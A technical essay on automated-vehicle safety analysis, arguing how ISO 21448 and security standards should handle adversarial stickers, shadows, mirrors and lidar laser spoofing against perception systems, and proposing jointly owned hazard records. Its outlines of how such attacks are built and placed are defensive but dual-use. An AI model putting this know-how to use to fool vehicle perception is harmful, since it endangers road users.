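# Adversarial Examples as Deliberately Induced Triggering Conditions in Perception Hazard Analysis

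## How perception hazards are analysed and what an adversarial example is

Perception hazard analysis is the part of vehicle safety engineering that deals with automated cars misreading their surroundings. A car can roll through a junction because it failed to recognise a sign, even when every camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) is working and the software runs as written. Low sun or a coat of mud can cause this failure by chance. One way to cause it deliberately is with an adversarial example, an input that someone alters or builds so that a learned model gets it wrong.

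Safety assessment in the car industry used to deal mainly with malfunctions in human-driven vehicles (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, covers functional safety, meaning the risk from things that break or were built wrongly, such as a dead sensor or a software bug.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) for driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, from driver assistance to driverless cars. The standard addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a system's specification or performance, rather than from faults. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires auditors to be competent in the standard. According to Putze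 and colleagues, the German rules on autonomous driving accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

Machine learning is a major reason a fault-free car can still perform inadequately. A trained network contains no written rule for what a stop sign looks like, so nobody can inspect or correct one. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) attribute the problem partly to biased or incomplete training data. They report that a model may react unpredictably to something new or treat two nearly identical inputs differently. Adversarial examples exploit the second weakness.

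### The hazard model

A driverless car approaches a junction with a stop sign. Traffic on the crossing road has priority and will not slow down. The car's camera captures the sign, a neural network classifies it, and planning software stops the car at the line. This usually works, but mud can cover the lettering, low sun behind the sign can flood the camera with glare, a hedge can grow across the sign, and wet snow can stick to its face.

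ISO 21448 defines terms for describing how a snow-covered sign can lead to harm. The approach to the junction is a *scenario*, a sequence of scenes that unfolds over time. The snow on the sign is a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off a harmful reaction in the system. It does so only in combination with a *functional insufficiency*, here a network trained on few snow-covered signs. The network fails to detect the sign, and the car enters the junction without stopping, which is *hazardous behaviour*. Harm occurs only if this behaviour can hurt somebody in the scenario, for example because a vehicle is on the crossing road, and nobody manages to avoid the collision.

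Functional insufficiencies come in two kinds. The snow case is a performance insufficiency, a limit on what the technology can do. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developer's requirements. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly. A stop sign that a road worker holds on a pole could be another example.

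If the network misses a stop sign, the car will still stop if it also has a map that marks the junction, provided that the map is right and the planning software gives it enough weight. ISO calls a shortcoming a single-point functional insufficiency if it can cause hazardous behaviour by itself, and a multiple-point functional insufficiency if it does so only in combination with shortcomings in other elements. The distinction determines how many elements an attacker has to defeat.

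Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. Defining it from those terms would therefore be circular. Putze and colleagues instead start from harm and work backwards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the remaining terms follow. These definitions are also the sensible choice for a team that has to quantify hazards and their causes.

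### From specification to service

The procedure follows the clauses of the standard. It begins with specification and design (clause 5), where the developer describes the function, its known limits and its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is meant for. For the stop-sign car, the developer must decide at this stage whether it will drive in snow.

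Hazard identification (clause 6) covers consequences, not causes. For example, the car might enter the junction without stopping, or brake hard for a nonexistent sign and cause a rear-end collision. For each hazard, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that the finished car must not exceed. This might be an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. The developer then translates the criterion into a validation target that can be tested, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length.

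The analysis of triggering conditions (clause 7) addresses causes. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the specification that preceded the present standard, the analyst starts from the known limits of each component to find scenarios that would expose them, and also from the environment and foreseeable misuse to find limits they would reveal. The 2019 text lists glare, weather, poor reflections and interference from other vehicles' radar or lidar among the factors to consider. The 2022 edition allows a condition to be called a "potential triggering condition" until tests confirm that it can cause the reaction.

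Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, worked through such an analysis for a test robot with four lidars and an emergency brake. The robot drives at a stationary object, and it brakes when the gap shrinks to a minimum safe distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is speed, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration. With the values in the paper (50 km/h, one second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²), the distance is about 40 metres. Each triggering condition affects a different part of this arrangement. Heavy snow can reduce the range of the lidars until the robot detects the object too late. Fog can produce false objects and make the robot brake unnecessarily, while heavy rain lengthens the stopping distance without affecting perception. The exercise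 covers only one condition at a time and one static obstacle, but it shows how an analyst traces a condition in the world through a particular component to something the vehicle does.

Once a trigger is on the list, analysts must judge whether the system's response to it is acceptable. Under the 2019 text, the probability of a hazardous event must be below the validation target, and there must be no scenario in which a specific vehicle fails systematically. ISO gives the example of a particular structure that makes an emergency brake overreact every time. A fleet may encounter the structure so rarely that the average looks excellent, even though a driver who passes it each morning experiences the failure every day.

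If the response is not acceptable, the developer modifies the function (clause 8). Better sensors or algorithms may help, and so may adding a different kind of sensor alongside the camera. The developer can also restrict the function, so that the car drives more slowly or not at all in conditions where the camera is unreliable. Another of ISO's options is to hand control back to the driver, if the car has one.

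Testing (clauses 9 to 11) depends on dividing all relevant scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Scenarios | At the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A clean sign in daylight |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Snow over the lettering, which the developer knows to be a problem |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A reflection from a new glass front that washes out the sign, which nobody has thought of |
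| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An odd mix of drizzle and street light that nobody has tested and that does no harm |

Developers evaluate area 2 directly, scenario by scenario. They can only sample area 3, through long test drives, random variation of scenario parameters and similar searches, until they can argue with enough confidence that the undiscovered scenarios pose little risk. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful modification then moves it to area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) caution in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, and that the risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe its outcome is.

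The developer then reviews the evidence and decides on release (clause 12). Field monitoring, which ISO added in 2022, follows release (clause 13). It can lead the developer to reopen the whole analysis if the fleet meets an unlisted trigger or if an assumption about traffic or the environment stops being true.

An example in an annex to the 2019 text shows that accepting a known trigger can depend heavily on how often it occurs. An emergency braking system uses radar and can mistake echoes from manhole covers and drink cans for obstacles. After modification and testing, one known trigger remains, a drink can that moves in front of the car. This is considered acceptable because moving cans are assumed to be very rare. That assumption is fair for litter blown by the wind, but it would be questionable for cans that somebody deliberately rolls into the road.

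### What exposure counts

Both standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To estimate risk, ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which the analyst rates every hazardous event on three scales. Severity is the extent of injury to people, not damage to property. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Exposure is the "state of being in an operational situation" that becomes dangerous if the failure under analysis occurs during it. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the engineering must be. SOTIF analysis assigns no such level, but under the 2019 text, developers may use the same ratings to adjust how much validation they do.

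Controllability is hard to apply to a driverless car. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues gave their robot the worst rating throughout, because no backup operator could step in. But the definition covers people near the vehicle as well as the driver, so a motorist on the crossing road who manages to brake would count. Putze and colleagues would also include the automated system, since it has taken over most of the driver's work.

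In ISO 26262, exposure describes the situations a vehicle encounters. For the stop-sign car, it is how often, or for what share of its operating time, the car approaches such a junction while other vehicles are crossing. It does not include how often the car fails to recognise the sign. The 2019 SOTIF text uses the term in the same way. Unintended braking causes a rear-end crash only if another vehicle is following, so the developer may take into account how often that happens.

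ISO 21448 has a separate quantity for the frequency of the trigger. Its diagrams call this "occurrence", and a note in clause 6.3 describes it as the "probability of encountering triggering conditions during the operating phase of the functionality". Putze and colleagues point out that neither standard formally defines the term. They also point out that ISO 21448 borrows its definition of exposure from ISO 26262, where the wording refers to failure modes and so does not quite fit a system without faults. They propose defining exposure as the state of being in a scenario where the hazard can lead to harm if the hazardous behaviour coincides with it, and defining occurrence as the note describes it.

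Analysts do not always separate exposure to a driving situation from the probability of a triggering condition. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues list heavy snow, heavy fog and heavy rain as triggering conditions in their analysis sheet and give each an exposure rating, the lowest on their scale for snow and rain and one step higher for fog. These ratings appear to describe the trigger, in this case the weather. Putze and colleagues report that earlier work in PEGASUS, a German research project, also sought to quantify exposure by estimating the probability of the triggering environmental conditions. Neither approach is unreasonable, but an assessor who finds a low exposure figure in a safety case has to check whether it refers to the situation or the trigger. A low figure for crossing traffic describes the road, while one for unreadable signs must account for everything that can make a sign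 unreadable.

An analyst cannot simply multiply the probability of being in a scenario by the probability of meeting the trigger there, because the two may be statistically dependent. Clause 6.3, as Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, requires a developer who uses exposure to argue for lower risk to account for this dependence. Suppose the car drives east towards its junction each morning. The sun is low when commuters fill the crossing road, so glare and heavy traffic coincide, and multiplying their yearly averages would understate the risk. Natural conditions produce such links by chance, through geography and timetables, but an attacker could create one deliberately by waiting for traffic.

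The security counterpart to HARA is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434. TARA rates an attack's impact and feasibility (how easy it is to carry out), but not the probability that anyone will attempt it. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so it is unclear which standard should cover a sticker on a road sign.

### Adversarial examples, patches and spoofed sensors

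An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. In the space of all possible pictures, the output changes at the boundaries where one label's score overtakes another's. Dirt or camera noise shifts a picture in a more or less arbitrary direction, and a small shift usually doesn't change the label. An attacker who can choose the direction can change the label with a much smaller shift. In the textbook illustration, an attacker changes every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign by an amount too slight for a person to notice, and the classifier outputs "speed limit" with high confidence. A picture altered in this way to cause an error is called an *adversarial example*.

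Changing every pixel requires access to the image data, which a person standing at a junction does not have. An *adversarial patch* does not require that access. It is a printed or projected pattern that causes the error while occupying only one area of the scene. For example, a passer-by sees a stop sign with a sticker on it, and the camera records this accurately, but the network fails to report a stop sign.

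*Sensor spoofing* corrupts the sensor's measurement, whereas a patch causes a sound measurement to be misinterpreted. The attacker sends the sensor a false signal so that it detects something absent or misses something present. For example, a roadside device might fire laser pulses into a car's lidar, timed like genuine echoes, making the lidar register an obstacle in an empty lane. Analysts can use this distinction to decide where to look for the insufficiency and which kind of measure might help, since a better classifier is of limited use if its input data are false.

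All three fit the hazard model unchanged. The sticker replaces the snow as the triggering condition, the network's sensitivity to the sticker is the performance insufficiency, and the rest of the chain, from the missed stop to the vehicle on the crossing road, is the same. The difference is in the origin of the trigger. An *induced condition* is a triggering condition that a person brings about on purpose, and any other is a *natural condition*.

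Some of ISO's own examples are close to adversarial examples. The 2019 text describes an optical illusion of a child running into traffic, drawn on the road surface, which some places use to make drivers slow down. The drawing is meant to fool human eyes, but ISO notes that it can also fool a vision system. The suggested countermeasures include radar and an analysis of optical flow, the way points in the image move from frame to frame, which can help tell a flat picture from a standing child. The same document suggests tests with randomised inputs, including images with altered patches and radar data with ghost targets. These resemble adversarial patches and spoofed echoes, but the altered patches are random, whereas an attacker searches for a patch that works.

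### Two assumptions behind the method

The procedure assumes that triggering conditions occur at a rate someone can estimate. Acceptance criteria are often expressed as a rate of harm, and Reichenbächer and colleagues infer from clause 10.7 that a developer must know how probable the known hazardous scenarios are. Such estimates are hard to obtain even for natural conditions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) calls for a new type of statistics for triggering conditions, with units, boundary values and a way to measure the ground truth, and lists the dependence between triggers and scenarios as a further difficulty. These are difficulties of measurement, since a natural condition such as snowfall has a frequency even if no one has recorded it.

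The other assumption is that *test scenarios represent the conditions the system will meet in service*. Clause 11 calls for testing that covers the possible scenario space representatively, and the 2019 text calls for a rationale that the distribution of test inputs matches either the general operating environment or the specific use case. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a method to derive the probabilities of driving scenarios from data that production cars collect on the road, so that tests can reflect the traffic those cars meet. This approach uses past driving to represent future driving. That is reasonable for mud, foliage and low sun, which don't depend on how a classifier works or which scenarios its developer has tested, but a person placing a sticker can take both into account.

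## Deciding whether a deliberately produced condition belongs in the analysis

If an analyst lists "sticker on the stop sign" as a potential trigger, a colleague may object that stickers are a security matter. Both can cite ISO 21448, because its scope section excludes cybersecurity threats but does not define them. The standard also excludes feature abuse, meaning "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hands-on check would be an example.

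The scope statement alone seems to support the colleague's view, since putting up a sticker to fool a car is an attack. But the standard's introduction has a table that matches the causes of hazardous events with the standards that address them, and several of its rows could cover a sticker.

### Where a sticker falls in Table 1

The rows that matter here are these:

| Cause of the hazardous event | Where ISO assigns it |
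|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or by other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several standards on electrical disturbances |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

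A stop sign is passive infrastructure. If snow on it is part of the vehicle's surroundings, vinyl on it would seem to be too. But most of ISO's examples affect a car without anyone intending it, and the scope statement excludes cybersecurity threats, wherever they arise.

The misuse row allows for people outside the car, so it could cover a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car just to watch it brake. However, a note in the ISO standard excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation" from foreseeable misuse. The note can be read as either excluding or allowing a sticker placed on a road sign, because the sticker leaves the car itself unaltered but may be meant solely to change how the car operates.

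The attack row is narrower than the scope statement because it covers only attacks that exploit *vehicle security vulnerabilities*. The person at the sign does not break into the car, send it a message or touch it. A security engineer could reasonably count a network's sensitivity to certain patterns as a vulnerability, since it is a weakness open to exploitation. But the attack row would then overlap with the row on artificial intelligence, which ISO assigns to ISO 21448 alone.

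The overlap follows from the hazard model, in which some rows describe functional insufficiencies inside the car and others describe triggering conditions outside it. The network's weakness falls under SOTIF whatever exposes it. The dispute is only about whether the sticker belongs in the analysis as a triggering condition.

### Four cases at the junction

Suppose somebody sprays a tag across the stop sign, with no thought of cars, and the paint hides two of the letters. This change in the vehicle's surroundings falls wholly within SOTIF. It counts as a natural condition, even though a person made it, because nobody meant to produce the trigger. Dede, Hamon and colleagues treat stickers the same way when describing sign recognition in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European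 Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They note that performance drops when obstacles or stickers hide part of a symbol, as it does in direct sunlight or heavy rain. An analyst can estimate how common such defacement is by counting defaced signs.

A prank is harder to classify. Suppose some teenagers have heard that driverless cars are easy to confuse, so they put a skateboard sticker over the "O" on a stop sign and wait to film what happens. They mean to affect the car but know nothing about its network. The closest row is foreseeable misuse by other road participants. If the note on intentional alterations rules that out, the sticker is still part of the surroundings, which ISO 21448 also covers. The attack row fits poorly because the teenagers have not identified a vulnerability, though they may find one by luck. The analyst should still tell the security team, since pranks will cluster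 where there are driverless cars and spectators, and one popular video could multiply them, which a count of defaced signs would not predict.

A pattern that someone has optimised against one particular model falls much more clearly to the security team. A photograph in the JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) shows a stop sign with a sticker that made a recognition system classify it as "end of speed limit". At the junction this could be worse than a missed sign, because the planning software might also speed the vehicle up. The attacker has found a specific weakness and built an input to exploit it, which is close to the ordinary meaning of an attack on a vulnerability. The weakness is still a functional insufficiency of an algorithm, so the row on artificial intelligence also applies.

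How the attacker developed the pattern also matters. According to the JRC, an attacker can do this without knowing the model's inner design, by getting into the car's computer system and monitoring the model's outputs. The brief describes 2019 work in which researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely entered a commercial car's systems through software vulnerabilities, then produced adversarial examples that made its lane assistance steer towards the opposite lane. The break-in clearly falls under ISO/SAE 21434. But an attacker can also develop a pattern on a substitute model, without access to a vehicle, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to a similar one, as Dede and colleagues explain. Of two identical stickers at the junction, one could therefore have involved a conventional cyberattack and the other not.

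In the remaining case, somebody stands by the road and aims a laser at the car's lidar. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which Cao and colleagues used laser interference to remove the measured points of real obstacles, so that the detector missed them. The attacker acts directly on a component of the vehicle with equipment brought for the purpose. Of the four cases, this one fits the attack row best. It still has a natural counterpart. If the sensor cannot reject pulses from other sources, a junction crowded with lidar-equipped cars might expose the same weakness.

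The camera may record much the same thing for the graffiti, the prank and the optimised pattern: a red octagon with a patch on it. An optimised pattern should fool its target more reliably than a random one, but the image doesn't show why somebody put it there, and an investigator who examines the sign after a collision may not be able to tell either. Sorting these conditions by intent therefore separates their histories but not the inputs that the car has to handle.

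### The argument over intent and effect

One argument for classing adversarial examples as cybersecurity is that they call for different evidence from natural conditions. A survey of signs can measure how often mud hides them, but not how often someone will put up an optimised pattern next year, because that depends on who wants to, what they know and what equipment they have. Security engineers routinely deal with such questions. They also have procedures for responding to incidents, managing newly discovered vulnerabilities and distributing patches after release, which Dede and colleagues recommend that the car industry apply to artificial intelligence. An attacker can also study a countermeasure and design around it, whereas mud does not adapt.

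Published classifications mostly follow this view. Dede and colleagues divide AI-related threats into intentional and unintentional, and class adversarial attacks as intentional. The JRC brief separates malfunctions in natural driving conditions from those an adversary causes deliberately. It covers weather, lighting and vegetation under safety, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

Yan and Yin also report that research on adversarial examples usually belongs to cybersecurity, and that physical examples are more closely linked to it than digital ones, apparently because physical attacks are more serious in practice. Based on Table 1, digital examples seem to have the closer link. Altering an image in the car's memory requires breaking into the car, which is a typical security problem, while a sticker requires no access to the vehicle.

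The argument for keeping adversarial examples in SOTIF is that snow and stickers lead to the same missed stop through a weakness in the same network. The introduction to ISO's SOTIF standard lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. This wording does not limit the variations to natural ones. ISO's 2019 text also treated a deliberate illusion, a road drawing of a running child, as a SOTIF problem, though the drawing is aimed at human drivers.

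Supporters of a cybersecurity classification concede part of this. Dede and colleagues state that the same technical challenges underlie intentional and unintentional threats, and that progress on these challenges benefits both safety and security. Their report describes stickers as an everyday obstruction in the chapter on how perception works, and as a typical attack on a stop sign in the executive summary.

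Yan and Yin go further by linking adversarial robustness to three open problems in SOTIF: rare scenarios, the complexity and diversity of automated driving systems, and the opacity and uncertainty of learned models. They regard malicious signs and obstacles as part of the environment in which a self-driving car operates. They also propose simulating bad weather and sensor failures in tests with *universal adversarial examples*, in which one perturbation misleads a model on many different images. However, they report no experiment showing that a network that withstands such perturbations will also cope with sleet. They acknowledge that studies of how robustness relates to a model's uncertainty have not yet covered automated driving.

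Natural and deliberately produced conditions share only some remedies, although a common argument for the SOTIF classification is that the remedies are the same. A map that marks the junction helps against both snow and stickers. Adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, addresses only the stickers. Dede and colleagues warn that it protects against a limited set of attacks and significantly affects accuracy and training time, and Yan and Yin also describe a loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A security team that ordered such training on its own could make the car better at recognizing signs with stickers but worse at recognizing clean ones, so the SOTIF analyst needs to know about the change.

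Intent affects how likely a condition is and how long a countermeasure will last, but not what happens when the car reaches the line. The most workable reading of ISO's exclusion is that it removes the attacker's motive, skill, equipment and access from the analysis and leaves the network's weakness where Table 1 puts it. ISO does not say this explicitly, and a security team could reasonably read the exclusion more broadly.

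However, the broad reading could leave a sticker on a road sign unexamined. The SOTIF analyst might exclude it as a cybersecurity threat, while the security analyst checks the car's networks, ports and radio links and finds no entry point that corresponds to a road sign. Both files would still look complete. Analysing the sticker twice would waste some effort, but that is a much smaller problem than missing it.

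### What other standards and the law require

ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components with learned models without replacing either standard. That description gives no reason to think that ISO/PAS 8800 lifts the exclusion of cybersecurity threats.

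Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how a developer could derive requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. Their example is a module that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may take both hands off the wheel. They require its accuracy to fall by less than 1% under position errors of up to 5 metres, noisy or blurred camera images, and light to moderate rain or fog. An attacker who spoofs the satellite signal could cause a larger position error. The example is only a proof of concept, so it does not mark the limits of ISO/PAS 8800, but it shows that a developer can meet a careful robustness requirement without obtaining any evidence about attacks.

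UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It leaves the details of security engineering to other standards, so it does not specify which team should analyse a sticker either.

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval and requires the manufacturer to have a management system that treats the associated risks. The text on EUR-Lex defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a lidar fits this definition fairly well, because the lidar is an electronic component and the attacker interferes with its measurement. A sticker on a sign fits less clearly, because the camera works normally and receives ordinary daylight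 from the altered sign. An assessor could include the sticker only by treating the pattern itself as a threat to the component that processes the image, and a manufacturer could dispute that interpretation in good faith.

The newest rules approach the question from the safety side. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted an international framework for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as numbered on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. There are two instruments because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements with different certification systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)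 explains that they cover cars that perform the whole driving task within a defined operational design domain, including those that sometimes require a person to take over.

Both instruments rely on a safety case. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Under the draft technical regulation, a manufacturer has to argue that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

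That obligation, as Sidley describes it, does not depend on whether somebody caused the hazard on purpose. A manufacturer would be unwise to omit stickers from its safety case on the grounds that ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity, particularly if its security file does not mention road signs either. An authority that asked about the stickers would be concerned with the risk to road users, and the manufacturer could not satisfy it by explaining how it divides the work internally.

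The distinction may matter again when manufacturers report incidents. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on how they should report cybersecurity issues under the new rules. The proposal would widen the wording from a compromised electronic control unit with a safety function to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit, and would require reporting to align with Regulation No. 155 where that applies. A car that runs a stop sign because of a sticker has no compromised control unit. Unless the manufacturer regards the sticker as a threat to one, staff who look only for security incidents could overlook the event, so the manufacturer needs to identify it through its safety reporting.

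EU rules on the approval of automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, similarly require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. The developer and the approval authority still have to decide whether a junction with an altered sign is a relevant scenario.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. However, Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older approval laws, including those for motor vehicles, from most of the Act. As adopted, Article 15 therefore does not directly bind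 the manufacturer of a type-approved car. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on safety components that use artificial intelligence. In 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, the JRC brief predicted that vehicle regulations would need to adapt to it.

A manufacturer thus has a duty to control unreasonable risk and to manage cyber threats, but these instruments do not make clear which analysis should cover the sticker, so the manufacturer has to decide.

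### One record with two owners

A workable rule is to record each condition once, name an owner for it in both the SOTIF team and the security team, and agree in advance what results they will exchange. The record should describe the condition physically and leave out the motive. If an entry reads "malicious sticker", the SOTIF team may pass it on and forget it, but both teams can examine a "patch covering part of the sign face". Graffiti, pranks and optimised patterns are then possible sources of one condition. The laser needs its own record because it acts on a different sensor in a different way.

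| Entry | Owner | For the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Physical condition | Both | A patch of any pattern on the sign face, up to an agreed size |
| Effect on the car | SOTIF | The network misses or misreads the sign, and the car fails to stop unless its map marks the junction |
| Harm | SOTIF | A side collision, with a rating for severity and for whether the crossing driver could avoid it |
| Means of producing it | Security | The knowledge, equipment and access that each source requires, with a feasibility rating for the deliberate ones |
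| Reasons to reopen | Both | A retrained network, a changed map, a newly published attack or a report from the fleet |

The SOTIF team gives the security team the hazardous behaviour and the severity of its outcome, which the TARA needs for its impact rating. It also states whether the network's failure alone is enough to cause that behaviour or whether an attacker would also have to defeat the map. In return, the security team supplies the feasibility rating and its assumptions, such as whether the attacker needs a car of the same model to experiment on. It also describes the most effective patterns it knows, so that the SOTIF team does not test only random stickers. The rating must stay labelled as feasibility in the SOTIF analysis, because an analyst who sees "low" in a column of exposure ratings may take it for a low frequency.

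If the teams cannot agree where a new condition belongs, the SOTIF team should open the record, because it can establish whether the car reacts dangerously even if it knows nothing about an attacker. If the car responds safely to every version of the condition that either team can devise, the security team has less to do. The rule duplicates some administration, and it works only if the owners have the authority to request tests paid for from each other's budgets.

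Neither owner should be able to close the record alone. Abbaspour and colleagues assessed the same event, hands-off driving becoming available on the wrong road, under both the functional safety and SOTIF standards. Their HARA gave it the lowest classification, with no special safety requirements, partly because the driver remained responsible. Their SOTIF assessment assigned the same severity and controllability, and these ratings were high enough to require further assessment of the remaining risk. A team that relied on the HARA would have dropped a hazard that the SOTIF standard required it to pursue. Similarly, a security team could drop a sticker from the analysis because it is difficult to produce, even if the SOTIF team has found that ordinary graffiti makes the car miss the sign.

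## Finding the triggering conditions that someone could produce on purpose

Most SOTIF teams already keep a list of natural triggering conditions, many of which a person could produce with ordinary objects. But some attacks have no natural counterpart, so a team that works only from its list will miss them. The analyst therefore needs two passes. In the first, the analyst checks whether somebody could produce each condition on the list. In the second, the analyst starts from the weaknesses of the sensors and networks and looks for any physical input that would expose them, even one that never occurs naturally.

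### Working through the natural conditions

*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) lists triggering conditions for an automated road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. It describes each condition by its source in the environment, the stage of perception it affects and its effect there. The list contains 87 conditions from seven kinds of source, including leaves, rain and pedestrians. The team tested 20 of them on a campus road. Fifteen made the sweeper behave unexpectedly, and eight of those led to risky behaviour. Water droplets on the lidar cover nearly caused a collision, which the safety driver had to prevent. When fallen leaves covered part of the camera, the sweeper could no longer recognise pedestrians but kept driving as normal.

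The team had to stage the conditions for these tests with real objects. Its list includes a billboard with a picture of a person and a dull cloth draped over the kerb. If engineers can do this on a campus road, a stranger can probably do it elsewhere.

Xing and colleagues rated the worst case of each condition for probability, from E1 (lowest) to E4, and the resulting perception failure for criticality. These ratings are a sensible way to decide which natural conditions to test first, but the first pass for conditions someone could produce on purpose has to cover the whole list, including entries with low ratings. A carton that reflects almost no laser light may be very rare as litter, but someone can deliberately put one in the road.

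For each condition, the analyst asks whether a person could produce it, at what cost, from where and for how long, and whether that person could choose the place. Duration matters because a pattern that stays on a sign for a month affects every car of the same model that passes. An attacker who can choose the place can look for a junction with fast crossing traffic and a poor view.

| Natural condition | What a person could do | Cost | From where | How long it lasts | Choice of place |
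|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a sign | Put a sticker on it | Very low, but higher for an optimised pattern | At the sign, once | Until someone removes it | Any sign within reach |
| Shadow across a sign | Set up an object that casts a shadow of a chosen shape | Low | Between the sign and the sun | Until the sun moves on | Signs in direct sunlight |
| Glare | Direct a lamp, laser or reflected sunlight at the sign or the camera | Low for a mirror, higher for an aimed laser | Anywhere with a clear line of sight | While the person keeps aiming | Wide |
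| Worn lane markings | Lay a patterned patch on the road | Moderate | On the carriageway, once | Until it wears off or a road crew removes it | Quiet stretches of road |
| Lidar returns lost in rain | Suppress the returns from one object with a laser | High, in both equipment and skill | At the roadside, aiming at a moving sensor | Seconds, while the car is in range | Wherever the equipment fits |

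The costs and durations are judgements for a first draft, and the security team should correct them.

Natural-looking objects can mislead a classifier, as stickers can. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) describes attacks that use a single leaf on a sign, and examines how the leaf's size, colour and rotation affect the result. The attacker gains plausible deniability, because the leaf could have blown over from a nearby tree. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) extends the idea to snow. Fleet reports of "leaf on sign" might therefore include a few leaves that were placed deliberately.

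Shadows were already a problem for developers of sign recognition before anyone used them in an attack, as *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) points out. Zhong and colleagues used them for an attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), partly because a sticker requires access to the sign and a printer that can reproduce the right colours. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) explains how the attack works. The attacker draws a dark polygon on a picture of the sign, has a computer try many shapes and positions, and then reproduces the most effective shadow on the real sign. Unlike a sticker, the shadow drifts and changes shape within the hour as the sun moves, which limits the attack.

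The glare row combines two mechanisms. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. That was a recognition failure, whereas a light aimed into the lens spoils the image itself. The analyst should split such a row into two records, because a lens hood or a second camera might help against a light in the lens but not against a light on the sign.

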